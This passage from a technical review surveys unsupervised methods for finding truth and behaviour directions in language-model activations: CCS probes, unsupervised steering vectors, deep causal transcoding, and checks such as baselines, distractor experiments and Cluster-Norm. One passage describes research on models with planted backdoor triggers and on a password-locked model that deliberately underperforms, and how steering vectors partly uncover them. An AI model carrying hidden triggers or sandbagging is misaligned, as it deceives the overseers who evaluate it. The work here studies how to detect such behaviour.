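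The researchers estimated both directions from statements on six topics, such as chemical symbols and the meanings of Spanish words. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements on topics left out of training, with an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The researchers also averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset. Two principal components explained more than 60% of the variance in these averages and had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P, respectively. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third major component, and five other models showed a similar two-dimensional pattern.

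Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth occupies at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics. Some features therefore seem to track truth only within one topic.

The order of the directions also varies between models. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top direction of the pair differences had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P, the matching direction, and 0.157 with t_G, the truth direction. He also proves that the calculation gives the same axis if the true and false labels are scrambled within the pairs. It uses truth labels only to write the pairs, so nothing in it makes the truth direction rank above the matching direction.

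*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that training can affect which property is more prominent. In two base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a probe trained on simple statements ranked negated statements about places in the wrong order. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belong together and to ignore the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked them correctly. A researcher should therefore examine several of the top directions rather than assume that the first one represents truth.

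### Directions that classify and directions that intervene

Schouten and Bloem hoped to find two directions for each feature. One would be best for classifying statements, and the other would be the direction in which to push the activations to make the model treat a false statement as true. These can differ when another feature lies at an oblique angle. Suppose truth, s, moves the activations along the first axis, while the topic, z, moves them along the diagonal:

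a = s(1, 0) + z(1, 1)

Pushing along (1, 0) changes s without affecting z. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels z, so the best probe for s is (1, −1). If s and z are independent and each has a variance of 1, the ratio form returns this probe. The difference form returns roughly (1, −0.62), which lies between the probe and the push direction. Starting from D instead of C doesn't help, because it gives the same set of directions in each form.

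A known way to convert a probe into a candidate for intervention is to multiply it by the covariance matrix of the activations. In this example, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the probe (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the same step turns the best linear probe for two labelled groups into the difference between their means.

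They also tested whether the distinction matters in practice, using labelled data on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from a probe-like one to the difference of means, adjusting the strength of each push so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for changing the model's behaviour were at least as close to the difference of means as those that worked best for classification. For sentiment, however, a direction part of the way towards the probe had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for classification and steering.

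Schouten and Bloem measured only classification, in one layer of one model. Both forms also assume that each feature lies along a straight line in activation space, so they could miss a feature that the network represents in another way, even if it satisfies the constraint perfectly.

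## Finding several directions by their effect on the output

The searches described so far choose a direction by the values it gives to a set of inputs. A researcher can instead add a candidate direction to the activations while the network is running and see what changes. If a small push at an early layer causes a large change at later layers, those layers are sensitive to that direction. This search needs no consistency constraint, and it usually finds behaviors, such as answering in code, whereas CCS finds properties of statements.

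### Unsupervised steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They usually compute it from examples with and without the behavior they want. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) search for steering vectors without such examples.

1. Choose one or more prompts, an early source layer and a later target layer.
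2. Run the model normally and record the activations at the target layer.
3. Add a random vector θ of fixed length R at the source layer, for every token, and record the target layer again.
4. Adjust θ by gradient ascent to make the two recordings differ as much as possible, keeping its length at R.
5. Repeat from a new random vector, usually requiring it to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.
6. Generate text with each vector and read it to find out what the vector does.

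Let zᵢₜ(θ) be the target-layer activations for token t of prompt i when θ is added. Step 4 maximizes

Σᵢ [Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ]^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

The usual setting is p = 2. A higher value, such as 4, favors vectors whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens. With a single prompt, q doesn't change which vector is best, but setting it equal to p can help training get started when the first random vector has almost no effect.

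Mack and Turner's objective can find a direction that CCS would miss. Suppose the first entry of the activations varies a lot but later layers multiply it by 0.1, while the second barely varies but later layers multiply it by 10. The confidence term in CCS favors the first entry, because it produces large scores. A push of length one along the first entry changes the later layer by 0.1, while the same push along the second changes it by 10, so Mack and Turner's objective favors the second.

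If the length R is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner usually found a value in between that gave fluent but clearly different text. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed only the wording of the model's normal answer. Mack and Turner take this difference as evidence that the learned vectors lie along directions the network uses in later computations.

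The user decides how many vectors to train, and many of them may be uninteresting or do the same thing. On one prompt, Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors in Qwen-14B-Chat, and most only rephrased the usual answer. One made the model interpret ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to mine for diamonds, it recommended a pickaxe instead of describing industrial mining. In the smaller Qwen-1.8B, they trained 32 vectors on an arithmetic problem that the model normally answered without showing its steps. Seven made it reason step by step, and one raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

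### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, finds hundreds of vectors together. It also models the direction in which the target layer moves, whereas the earlier objective measures only how far it moves. Let Δ(θ) be the average change at the target layer, over all tokens and prompts, when the researcher adds Rθ at the source layer. Here θ has length one. The method approximates this change with a small network:

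Δ(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·θ)uₘ

Each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, so that a push along v at the source layer moves the target layer along u. The number α is the strength of the connection. The function σ is fixed in advance, and the version that worked best uses σ(x) = eˣ − 1.

One could fit this network by trying many random pushes, but in a space with thousands of dimensions a random push is nearly orthogonal to almost every v and reveals little about it. The method instead matches the derivatives of Δ at θ = 0, which describe how the target layer begins to respond to a push and how that response bends. For the exponential version, if R is small enough for the series of derivatives to converge, this is the same as maximizing

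Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ·Δ(vᵢ) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)(exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) − 1)

The first sum rewards input directions with a strong effect. The second penalizes any two input-output pairs that have both similar input directions and similar output directions. For two pairs of strength 1 with the same output direction, the penalty is 1.72 if their input directions are identical, 0.35 if the input directions have a cosine of 0.3, and zero if they are orthogonal. The objective therefore allows several orthogonal input directions with the same effect.

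The search starts from m input directions and repeats three steps about ten times. It makes the input directions orthogonal to one another, computes the output direction for each, and then moves each input direction towards a stronger effect along its output. This last step can tilt the directions towards one another again, so the final set is only roughly orthogonal. The main experiments used layer 10 as the source, layer 20 as the target, and m = 512. The value of m was a setting, so it is not an estimate of how many directions the model has. A run took about 30 seconds on one high-end graphics processor for a single prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters.

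A simpler version sets σ(x) = x and needs only one matrix calculation on the first derivatives. It can return no more directions than the layer has dimensions, and it is guaranteed to recover the true ones only if they are exactly orthogonal. Its best directions also generalized less well to new prompts than those of the exponential version.

### More than 800 directions for writing code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, looked for orthogonal vectors with the same effect rather than different effects. He used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 entries, and started from one of Mack and Turner's vectors, which had length 7 and made the model answer in Python.

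He added this vector at layer 8 and recorded the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt unrelated to programming. He then trained a new vector to reproduce that average. After every training step, he removed the new vector's components along the original vector and all the vectors already found. He placed no limit on the new vector's length.

The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to fall to zero. Jacob G-W read the text the model generated with each vector.

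| Position in the sequence | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 1 to the 800s | Code, mostly in Python |
| Late 800s | Often code, with some failures |
| From about 1,030 | Mostly no code |
| From about 1,300 | Mostly the model's normal answer |

He also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with each new vector and with the original one. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It stayed close to zero until about vector 700, then swung between low and high values, and finally settled at a high value. He measured it at only one token position on one prompt, and it was less reliable for other behaviors. One vector made the model write as an alien species, and another made it set science problems. Each appeared to have few copies judging by the divergence, but roughly 800 judging by the text.

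The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code. The average of the first 20 vectors also produced no code. A reader pointed out that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they produced code.

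Jacob G-W suggested two explanations but was unsure of both. The first was that the model stores common features redundantly so that it can combine them with many others without interference. Common behaviors should then have more copies than rare ones, but the alien vector seems to have had about as many copies as the coding vector. He also doubted that the model would need 800 copies. The second was that the vectors exploit inputs that the network never normally receives. Their length supports this, but they also worked on other prompts, which he took as evidence against it. He proposed checking whether the vectors are strongly present in the activations when the model writes code without steering.

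Another reader wondered whether each vector stood for a different token common in code. The main reason to think so was that averaging the vectors seemed not to work, so the results with rescaled averages weaken this idea.

Fabien Roger, who had tested recursive CCS, suggested that there might be a single direction d for coding and that each vector contained a little of it. The rest of the vector would be noise that the network largely ignores. For mutually orthogonal vectors, the squares of their cosines with d can add up to at most 1. If N vectors of length L each have a component of at least c along d, then

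N ≤ (L/c)²

Roger at first imagined cosines with d of about 0.3, which would allow only 11 orthogonal vectors. If 800 orthogonal vectors have equal cosines with d, each cosine can be at most 0.035, so a vector of length 20 has a component of at most 0.7 along d. If 0.7 is enough to make the model write code, up to 816 orthogonal vectors of length 20 could do so, but only 100 of length 7. Shortening one of the long vectors to length 7 would leave a component of about 0.25 along d, which fits the finding that the shortened vectors failed.

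This explanation also fits the success of the rescaled averages, because the components along d add up while the noise does not. The explanation requires the network to tolerate a lot of noise. Some evidence for this comes from GPT-2, where uniformly random pushes had much less effect than random pushes drawn to resemble real activations. But the effects may not depend so simply on a single component, and the rescaled averages worked less consistently for behaviors other than coding. One commenter proposed starting from a steering vector computed with labels, such as the difference between average activations on code and on prose. If this vector is close to d, the search should find far fewer orthogonal copies.

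Whatever the explanation, the number of orthogonal directions is a poor count of features if features are distinguished by their effects. If Roger is right, doubling the permitted length of the vectors could quadruple the count, up to the number of dimensions, without any change in the model. Orthogonal truth probes had the same problem, but it is more extreme here because Jacob G-W trained all 800 vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, so by effect they count as one feature.

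A search for different behaviors should separate the vectors' effects instead of the vectors themselves. A commenter on Mack and Turner's work proposed training several vectors together and maximizing the distances between the target-layer activations they produce. Because different kinds of gibberish could also be far apart, he suggested adding a term that keeps each result reasonably close to the model's normal activations. Another unsupervised method assumes that changing a model's behavior requires changing only a few underlying concepts, and uses this sparsity to separate them. It recovered the known causes in artificial tests.

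### Comparison with searching by constraint

A causal search can start from a single prompt, and the researcher doesn't have to name the behavior in advance, whereas a constraint-based search requires the researcher to know a rule that the feature obeys and to build inputs that isolate it. After a causal search, someone has to read the model's output with each vector and decide what the vector does. The researcher also has to choose the layers, the length R and the number of vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, picking the R that gave the most varied text worked reasonably well, since larger values made the model repeat itself.

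The causal search can find behavior that never appears in the data. Mack and Turner trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally but to say they loved cheese whenever the first two numbers were both zero. A second pair of numbers triggered a different fixed phrase. They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on one ordinary problem, and in both versions each planted behavior appeared with at least one of the vectors. CCS could not have found these behaviors from that problem, because it needs inputs on which the feature takes different values. Training does not reward a sparse autoencoder for representing a feature that is never active in its training data.

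The test was fairly easy because the planted phrases were very different from arithmetic and Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand. They failed to find a subtler planted behavior, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. Deep causal transcoding partly restored the performance of a mathematics model that had been trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model answered 3% of questions correctly without the password and 65% with it. The best of 512 directions raised the score without the password to 23%, but choosing that direction required 32 questions with known answers.

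A consistent probe shows only that information is present in the activations, while a successful steering vector shows that the network responds when its activations are pushed in that direction. The activations may never move that way on normal inputs, however, and optimization can force a network to produce almost anything. One reader noted that even an untrained network can be made to output a given fact if a researcher optimizes its input to produce it. This objection is weaker for Mack and Turner's search, which doesn't aim at any particular output, than for Jacob G-W's, which aims at a specific set of activations.

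A vector that brings out a real behavior may also change other things. When Mack and Turner applied the Minecraft vector and asked the model how to tame a wolf, it recommended fish, which is wrong in the game. Without the vector, the model answered correctly when they asked about Minecraft directly.

A direction's effect may also differ from one input to the next. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average but are unreliable for many behaviors. Two vectors that have the same effect on one prompt may therefore have different effects on others, so counting distinct effects requires comparing the vectors over many prompts.

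## Checking what the features found represent

A search for consistent directions produces a list of candidates but doesn't show what each one represents. A candidate could represent truth, human opinion or something unrelated to either, such as pleasantness, for which Schouten and Bloem found a direction in COPA. Researchers can narrow this down with a series of checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort, because a candidate that fails those needs no further work.

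### Baselines

A baseline of 50% is too low for judging a probe's accuracy on yes-no questions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested random probe directions without any training, and they averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

The scoring rule explains a little of this. Researchers score each CCS probe under whichever sign is more accurate, so a probe that would have scored 25% counts as 75%. On 400 test questions, guessing would average about 52% under this rule. The rest must come from the activations, where true and false answers on these datasets seem to differ so much that even a random direction partly separates them.

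Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline, but he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that an improvement from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, which is a large gain.

The next baseline is the loss from a constant guess, which is 0.20. Roger's trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on held-out pairs, which can happen even when a probe is accurate. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to the "Yes" text and 0.8 to the "No" text, and the right answer is "Yes". The averaged output is 0.575, so the probe gets the question right. But its loss on this pair is 1.20, six times that of the constant guess. A probe that produces many such results may be useful as a classifier, but it doesn't obey the consistency constraint on new data.

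A researcher should also compare CCS with methods that ignore consistency. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues tested two such methods. One applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within pairs, which is the CRC-TPC method described earlier. The other, k-means, sorts these differences into two clusters. On their main model, both performed well and varied less between random starts than CCS did.

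Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods that are each right on 90% of questions and make independent errors would agree on 82% of them. CCS and PCA always agreed more often than independent errors would predict. The researchers took this as a sign that the consistency rule has little effect. However, two methods that both detect truth would also tend to agree more often than independent errors would predict, because they would fail on the same hard questions.

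### Two theorems about the CCS loss

A probe can beat all these baselines and still read the wrong feature. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself cannot rule this out. Their first theorem concerns any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each question q and sets h(q) to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

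Putting these values into the loss gives

consistency = (h(q) + 1 − h(q) − 1)² = 0

confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The second line is zero because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always zero. The averaged output is ½(h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))) = h(q), so the probe answers every question according to the coin flip and still gets the lowest possible loss.

The second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction replaces both of its outputs by one minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, as in the symmetric version that Farquhar and colleagues used.

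Both proofs allow the probe to be any function of the text. A linear probe with a logistic output can't produce exactly 0 or 1, and there may be no direction that matches the coin flips. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent these classifications or that training would find them. A defender of CCS could reply that linear probes can only read properties that the network represents in a simple way, and that few of those behave like truth.

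Restricting probes to linear ones may rule out almost no division of the training questions into two sides. A linear probe with n weights can generally give any chosen scores to n texts, provided that their activations are linearly independent. The 600 pairs contain 1,200 texts, while GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries. Some linear probe would then fit almost any division of the 600 questions with a loss close to zero. The only exception is a division that puts every question on the same side, which centring rules out.

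Held-out pairs are a much better filter. Nothing makes a direction fitted to coin flips give opposite scores to the two halves of a new pair, so its loss there should be high. Filtering this way leaves properties that the network represents, and the reply is right that there are far fewer of these. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS then picks truth from among them.

### Adding a competing feature on purpose

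Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature to prompts on which the unsupervised methods worked. They used linear probes, with 50 random starts per method, on the language model Chinchilla 70B and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5.

In the first experiment, each film review appeared in a pair of prompts, one ending by calling it "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. In Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the pairs by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

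This is puzzling because the added word is the same in both halves of a pair and so shouldn't satisfy the constraint. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues, suggests that besides the answer and the added word, the network may represent a combination of the two, such as whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present.

| End of the text | "positive" present | "Banana" present | Exactly one present |
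|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | yes | yes | no |
| negative. Banana | no | yes | yes |
| positive. Shed | yes | no | yes |
| negative. Shed | no | no | no |

The last column changes within every pair, as truth does. Ordinary centring doesn't remove it, because it is "yes" for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones. A probe that reads this combination gives one answer to all the "Banana" questions and the opposite answer to all the "Shed" questions.

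The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the review itself. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, but in a T5 model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after several repetitions. The probes may not be reading a representation of Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a feature for whether her word matches the final word would give the same results.

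A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. In a few worked examples, she sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on three other models and found that ordinary CCS was highly accurate, so the result may be specific to certain models.

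Canavan and colleagues compared distractions of different strengths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, and changed one solution in each pair at random. Adding a statement that a character agreed with the changed solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the network represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

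These results only partly rebut the defence of CCS. Linear probes excluded most arbitrary classifications, but they didn't single out truth when another prominent feature was available. The distractions were mostly artificial, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does on ordinary data.

### Removing distractions with Cluster-Norm

If the distraction stays the same within each pair, the researcher may be able to remove it without knowing what it is. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method called Cluster-Norm.

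1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs whose averages are similar.
3. Within each group, centre and rescale the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train an unsupervised probe on the result.

Truth should mostly cancel out in the averages, so the clustering shouldn't divide the pairs by their answers. A word such as "Banana" appears in both halves of a pair, so it remains in the average. If the clustering puts all the "Banana" pairs together, the combined feature in the table above becomes constant among that group's "positive" texts and among its "negative" texts, so centring removes it.

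The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews, training 50 probes for each condition. The table gives the average accuracy on the reviews as a percentage.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

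Cluster-Norm clearly improved CCS, though CCS still did worse than the labelled probe. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, most ordinary CCS probes did no better than chance on the reviews, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. A researcher therefore can't tell from low accuracy on the intended feature which feature the probe has found instead.

Cluster-Norm helps less when the competing feature changes within pairs, as human opinion does. Such a feature cancels out in the averages, as truth does, so clustering cannot separate the two. Laurito and colleagues say that the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

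### New datasets and new wordings

A feature that represents truth should work on more than one kind of question. Roger trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets and found that it was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. This makes it unlikely that CCS had found a different shortcut in each one. But a feature that represents a human's likely answer would also pass this check.

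When Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer of GPT-J, while labelled probes were unaffected. Using activations from eight layers earlier reduced the problem. He tentatively suggests that the last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which an added phrase can change.

The instructions before the question can also affect how well these methods do. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and the other unsupervised methods in Chinchilla on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. The methods did better when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith had a similar effect. Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B on a different set of true and misleading claims.

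| Method | Plain prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |

The labelled probes were equally accurate with all three prompts, so the information was available in a linear form each time. The prompt changed how easily an unsupervised method found it. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is using labels to choose the feature, which isn't possible on questions without known answers.

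Negation is another useful test. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reproduced CCS and a labelled method and found that the probes did not generalise to negated statements, even when the training data included them. One possible reason comes from the later finding that truth and "the city and country match" lie along different directions. A probe that detects the second feature fails when a statement contains "not".

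Levinstein and Herrmann also argued on conceptual grounds that coherence alone can hardly isolate truth, because a probe may instead detect any property that usually accompanies truth in the model's training data, such as being widely believed.

A new dataset may also contain a different share of true answers. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct mathematics solutions, CCS and PCA became much worse. Every "Yes" text is then true and every "No" text is false, so centring should remove truth together with the answer word. Training only on incorrect solutions did no harm, though the same reasoning applies. In a search for malicious computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75.

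### Context and interventions

The truth of a statement can depend on what comes before it, and a good truth probe should respond only to relevant context. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes do this in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the context contained premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere". They compared the probe's outputs when the answer followed the real premises, unrelated premises, random characters, or no premises.

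They scored each irrelevant context by dividing its effect by the effect of the real premises. A score of 0 means that the context had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it changed the output as much as the real premises did. In Llama-2-7b, a labelled probe trained without premises responded sensibly to the real ones. On average, it gave 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted, compared with 0.50 when there were no premises. But the scores were 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Training with premises lowered them to 0.52 and 0.58, still far from zero.

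A further test used premises that the text called incorrect. Denying a supporting premise should stop it from raising the probability of the answer if the feature follows what the text asserts, but should make no difference if the feature follows the model's own view of the premise. The probes' results usually fell between these two patterns. In the later layers of the model OLMo-7B, instruction training made the output more sensitive to the denial. This suggests that a truth direction may partly represent "true according to the text", which differs from the model's own belief.

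Context can also shift a probe's values without changing the direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain statements and then used it on text in a chat format. The direction still separated true from false statements well, but the probe's absolute values shifted, so they compared the gap between two kinds of statement within the same format. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the feature had disappeared.

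A researcher can test whether the network uses a direction by pushing the activations along it. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b. The probe's output for answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about 10 percentage points, while its output for contradicted answers rose. One of the directions they used came from a variant of CCS that needs no labels. These changes are evidence that the network uses these directions, at least in part, when it draws inferences. They don't show whose view the directions represent, because a model that tracks what a speaker believes would need to draw the same inferences from the speaker's premises.

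The link with behaviour can be tested without an intervention. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to the model's own answers. The probes' outputs helped predict when the model would take back an answer, but they did not always match whether the answer was correct. The paper concludes that such probes may detect what the model judges to be true instead of what is true. This would suit Burns's purpose, since he wanted to find what the model believes even when it is mistaken.

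### Choosing the model's own belief

If several candidates pass these checks, the researcher can apply Burns's test, which uses questions that the model can answer but no human can. Including questions that even the model can't answer makes the test more informative.

| Candidate | Everyday questions | Only the model knows | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's belief | confident | confident | unsure |
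| What a human would say | confident | unsure | unsure |
| Pleasantness of the answer | depends on the tone | depends on the tone | depends on the tone |

The last row shows why confidence on hard questions is not enough. An answer can sound pleasant whether or not anyone knows if it is true, so a probe for pleasantness could pass Burns's test. That probe should fail a test on questions nobody can answer, because it would still be confident.

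The test also requires a probe whose confidence reflects the network's uncertainty, but the CCS loss rewards large scores however uncertain the network is. Suppose the human feature has a score of 0.5 on a hard question, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for "Yes". If training makes all the weights five times larger, the score becomes 2.5 and the probability 0.92. It is therefore better to compare the spread of a probe's scores on hard questions with the spread on easy ones, because the ratio between them doesn't change when all the weights grow by the same factor.

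Choosing the questions is harder, because the researcher needs ones on which people have no opinion but the model knows the answer. People often have firm opinions even on matters that nobody can know, such as what happens after death, so the human feature could indicate high confidence on these. It is also difficult to establish that the model knows an answer that no human can check. If neither candidate feature indicates a confident answer, the model may not know the answer, or the feature representing its belief may be missing from the list.

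Canavan and colleagues tested something close to the last column of the table. They mixed mathematics solutions, which are right or wrong, with political value statements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the political statements. They measured the share of the total variance in the scores that came from the solutions, weighting both sets equally.

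In Llama 3.1 70B, this share was below 60% for every unsupervised method and for every method trained only on easier labelled questions. If both sets have the same average score, a share of 60% means the mathematics scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. Some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics itself.

This is a warning for Burns's test, because a probe can track correctness fairly well and still give confident scores where there is no fact to know. But the evidence is only indirect. People have strong views on political values, so these statements are a poor substitute for questions beyond human knowledge. Some methods also seemed to distinguish the mathematics from the politics by type of text. And the experiment measured the confidence of one predictor at a time, whereas Burns wanted to compare two candidates on the same questions.

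Canavan and colleagues also tried using easy questions with known answers to choose among candidates. They scored up to 256 directions on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then combined the directions, giving more weight to those with a higher AUROC. Under their formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This weighting can reduce the influence of features unrelated to the size of numbers, such as political leaning, but it can't separate the model's belief from human opinion, because people know which number is larger. Like the ensembles described earlier, these combinations were not reliable on every dataset.

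Behaviour could also help identify which candidate represents the model's own belief. If a model retracts answers that contradict its belief, the candidate that best predicts these retractions is more likely to represent that belief. But a model that imitates people may also retract an answer because a person would, so this test has the same weakness unless the model's belief and the person's differ on the answer.

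The difficulty grows with the number of points of view the model represents. Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's hypothesis that there are only a few. They argue, without giving a count, that a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each of these would satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge. Experiments with labelled data support the weaker claim that a model can represent at least two points of view at once. Zhu and colleagues found attention heads from which linear probes could read both a character's belief and an all-knowing observer's, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found such heads in a model that also processes images.

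Hard questions would rule out the views of ordinary people, but they might not rule out those of a simulated expert who knows as much as the model. To distinguish the expert's beliefs from the model's own, the researcher would need questions on which the two disagree, and would have to know which answer the model accepts.

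## Counting the features that satisfy a constraint

The more truth-like features a model has, the harder it is to identify the one that represents its own belief. How many it has depends on what a researcher counts. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found accurate probes along 20 orthogonal directions and stopped there, so the total could be higher. But when he removed only the difference-of-means direction from the same activations, linear probes did no better than chance.

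A researcher could report any of four numbers:

- The number of orthogonal directions is how many times a researcher can find an accurate probe, remove its direction and find another. It measures how many backup probes the activations can supply.
- The number of dimensions needed for removal is the smallest number of directions a researcher has to ablate before no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant output. It measures how hard a label is to delete. For one yes-or-no label, it is never more than one, however many features predict the label.
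- The number of eigenvalues that stand out is how many clearly consistent directions the contrastive eigenproblem returns. It shows whether the pairs differ in more than one way, as Schouten and Bloem found for COPA.
- The number of functionally distinct classifiers is how many candidates remain after the researcher groups together all probes that sort the inputs in nearly the same way.

Burns's plan depends on the number of functionally distinct classifiers, because choosing between two probes matters only if they give different answers. The table shows all four counts for the artificial examples used earlier.

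| Count | Two noisy copies of one feature | Truth and human opinion, agreeing on 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the first find |
| Dimensions needed for removal | 1 | 1 for truth labels, 2 for both sets of labels |
| Eigenvalues that stand out (ratio form) | 1 | 2 |
| Functionally distinct classifiers | 1 | 2 |

### A test of functional distinctness

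A good way to test whether two probes read the same feature is to compare them on inputs chosen to distinguish the candidate features. Agreement on ordinary questions is a poor test because probes for different features may agree on most of them, and noise may make two probes for the same feature disagree.

1. Align the signs. If two probes agree on fewer than half of ordinary inputs, reverse one of them.
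2. Measure the noise. Train each probe twice, on separate halves of the training data, and record how often the two versions disagree.
3. Collect inputs that should split the candidates, such as popular misconceptions, stories about a character with a false belief, or pleasant falsehoods. If it is unclear what the candidates represent, take the inputs on which they disagree.
4. Reword these inputs and compare the probes again.
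5. Count the probes as distinct if they disagree on the reworded inputs much more often than two versions of the same probe do.

Rewording matters because many sampled disagreements are random errors. Suppose two probes read the same feature and each makes a random error on 5% of inputs, so they disagree on 9.5% of inputs. If the errors on a new wording are independent, the probes will again disagree on only 9.5% of the inputs selected in step 3. If the probes instead read two features that differ on 10% of inputs, with the same error rate, they disagree on about 18% of inputs at first and on 51% of the selected inputs after rewording.

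Some errors will recur, for example if one probe is inaccurate on arithmetic questions however they are phrased. The researcher should therefore read the inputs on which the probes keep disagreeing before deciding that there are two features.

A researcher can compute the covariance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues on the splitting inputs as a quick first check. A value near 1 means that the two probes' scores still rise and fall together on those inputs.

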